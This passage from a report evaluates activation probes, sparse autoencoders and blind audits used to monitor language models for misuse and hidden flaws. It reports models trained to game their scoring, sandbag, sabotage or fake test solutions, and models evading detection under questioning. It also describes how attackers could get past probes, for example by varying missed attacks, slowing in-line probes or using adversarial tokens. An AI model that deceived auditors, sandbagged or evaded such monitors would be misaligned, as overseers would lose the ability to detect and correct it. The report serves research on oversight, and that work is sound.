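Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Reading 8% of prompts of ordinary length would cost about a twelfth as much as reading them all, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings. The error bars are wide, and the ranking of the best designs is uncertain.

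These error rates come from test datasets. The paper says the work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but it gives no error rates for the live service.

Anthropic's system has a similar structure but monitors the model's answer as well as the request. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a text classifier, and the system averaged the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. It refused 0.05% of queries. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why the combination outperformed either one. The system needed 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous safeguard.

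### Adaptive attacks and replayed attacks

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". For the reworded attacks in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised known harmful requests without any feedback from the selected probe, which still missed 42% of them. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe stopped might do better.

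A later study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), seems far more encouraging. The researchers built a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and scores every token. They trained it on more than a million passages that a language model had labelled as harmful or harmless.

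The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the main test, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. The researchers had set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in an earlier sample. In the main test, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%), which explains some of its lead, but it also did better when the researchers compared the monitors at equal false-alarm rates. The test labels came from the same automated procedure as the training labels, which may have favoured the probe.

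For the attack test, the researchers used records from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks with the probe attached.

| | Attacks | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded against Beam without the probe | 1,282 | 8.27% |
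| Flagged before the answer began | 1,171 | 7.55% |
| Flagged during the answer | 24 | 0.15% |
| Never flagged | 87 | 0.56% |

In the 0.56% figure, an attack counts as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the answer ended, by which time a user might already have read something useful. Counting only alerts before the answer began gives 0.72%, so this choice makes little difference. Both figures assume every alert would have led to an effective intervention.

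The more serious limitation is that Shade was never run against the probe. It had adapted its attacks to Beam's other safeguards, and nothing in that process discouraged wording that the probe would recognise. The replay therefore shows that the probe catches most attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who encountered the probe could abandon the 1,195 attacks it flagged and develop variations on the 87 it missed.

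The average also understates what a persistent attacker could do. Before the researchers added the probe, Shade had succeeded at least once with 77 of the 88 behaviours. Afterwards, it still had at least one unflagged success with 16. For an attacker who needs only one success, that fall matters more than the fall in the average from 8.27% to 0.56%. Repeated failures are risky for the attacker, though, because a company can close an account that triggers hundreds of alerts.

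Anthropic's test is closer to a fresh adaptive attack. People in a bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system with its probe in place, so they could change tactics when it stopped them. Their task was to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that worked on more than five questions, but no method that worked on all eight.

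This is better evidence of robustness than a replay, but it does not firmly establish that the new system is safer than the previous one. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older safeguard. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, also broke an intermediate version that had no probe.

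### Running a probe during a conversation

A probe needs little arithmetic, but it can still slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, the service produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the system needed five processors instead of four.

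Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out that most tools for reading activations were built for research and do not work inside the software that serves live models. Khatri's open-source alternative can run a probe in line, where the probe can stop an answer before the next token, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay. With an in-line probe, the operator must decide what happens if the probe takes too long. Letting the answer through gives an attacker a reason to slow the probe down, but blocking it means that ordinary users are refused because of a technical fault.

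### Sparse autoencoders and small changes of wording

A probe looks for one thing that its developers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is meant to show which concepts are active in a model without anyone listing them first. Single activations are hard to interpret because each usually contributes to many concepts. The autoencoder converts them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from the few that are not:

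z = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations, z is the longer list and ĥ is the reconstruction. The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b to keep ĥ close to h. Researchers then label each entry of z by looking at the texts that activate it. One entry might respond to sports news and another to legal language.

If the labels are reliable, a small change in wording should leave most of the active concepts the same. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this on three open models with two to nine billion parameters. They changed or added one token in short texts and measured how many of the most active concepts remained.

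A token chosen to disrupt the result left only 20% to 30% of the original concepts among the most active. A token chosen to make the concepts resemble those of an unrelated text could nearly double the overlap with them. An ordinary synonym, chosen without hostile intent, reduced the overlap with the original concepts to between 66% and 73%, but it did not switch any of the individually tracked concepts on or off, so some labels may be more stable than the whole list.

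The hostile changes had little effect on simple probes on the same activations. These probes tested for general properties, such as whether a request was harmful, and their rate of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model's internal representation of the text had evidently changed much less than the list of concepts suggested. But the comparison favours the probes, because the researchers chose the tokens to mislead the autoencoder. Changes aimed at the probes might have done more damage.

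The attack also needed access to the model and its autoencoder, which an ordinary user of a commercial service lacks. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that autoencoder concepts may be unsuitable for monitoring without further processing. However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes built on these concepts outperformed probes on raw activations when little computing power was available during use.

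### Blind searches for a planted flaw

In a blind audit, one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. This tests whether a tool leads an investigator to the flaw, whereas a demonstration on a known flaw shows only that evidence of the flaw exists.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim of exploiting the scoring system used in its training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered the aim.

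*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. Two of five models deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless. With 160 person-hours, questioning and probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, exposed the model they had missed, but they still classified only two of five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model without examining any.

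Taylor and colleagues concluded that models can evade detection under questioning, and that probes were more promising but prone to false alarms. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often an audit would fail, but the false alarms matter to regulators because an audit that wrongly accuses honest companies is hard to enforce.

Anthropic's own exercise went better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. According to the January 2026 paper highlights, the audit also depended on a person reading transcripts, because the automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage.

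Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests. None of the models disclosed its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses described the behaviour.

| Exercise | Auditor | Access | Result |
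|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams | Auditing tools | Three teams found the flaw |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One team | Questioning and probes | 1 of 5 models right |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team | Could also train the models | 2 of 5 models right |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person and an AI agent | Anthropic's pre-release audit methods | 5 of 5 models right |
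| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% of runs |

The best black-box set-up used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. White-box tools did less well. They raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. In one case they helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but two black-box tools found it in 15.

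Access to a model's internals therefore did not guarantee success in these exercises. The agent often ignored useful tools or followed false leads, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same evidence. It is also unclear whether any of these results apply to flaws that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that planted behaviours come from narrow extra training, and that a tool's success with them may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

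### Detecting a misuse and explaining a decision

A probe flags a request for help with hacking when the model's activations resemble those produced by earlier requests that people labelled harmful. The flag is enough to stop an answer or alert a reviewer, but it does not show what in the request mattered or why the model would have answered as it did.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could predict when a language model was about to invent something, but adjusting the activations the probes read did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. If the probes had located the cause of the errors, adjusting those activations should have helped to correct them. In all but the smallest models, the model's own confidence in its output also predicted the errors at least as well as the probe did.

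White-box tools can sometimes get closer to an explanation. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three odd aims in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. Autoencoder concepts pointed directly to the planted aims, and suppressing these concepts eliminated the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the researchers knew which prompts brought out each aim and compared them with ordinary ones. An investigator without that knowledge may find the right evidence and misunderstand it. In one *AuditBench* case, the autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the agent did not work out that the model was faking solutions to programming tests.

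Interpretability tools may be most useful when a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable. *Pando* (2026) compared white-box methods with questioning alone. When the models' explanations were truthful, questioning did at least as well as every white-box method. White-box access helped only when the explanations were missing or false and the tool isolated the features that determined the decision.

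Ruth's lender uses a model to summarise bank statements. Suppose a probe can identify applicants' ethnicity from the model's activations with 95% accuracy. The model may contain this information without using it to produce the summaries. To find out whether ethnicity affects them, the lender would have to compare the model's summaries of paired statements, as in a bias test, or suppress the information inside the model and see whether the summaries change.

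Developers can check a misuse probe against thousands of labelled requests, but they have no comparable labels for why a model summarised Ruth's statements unfavourably. With a readable points table, she could check the reason herself. A bank that rents its language model would have to ask the model's owner to run the test, and Ruth would have to trust both the bank and the owner.
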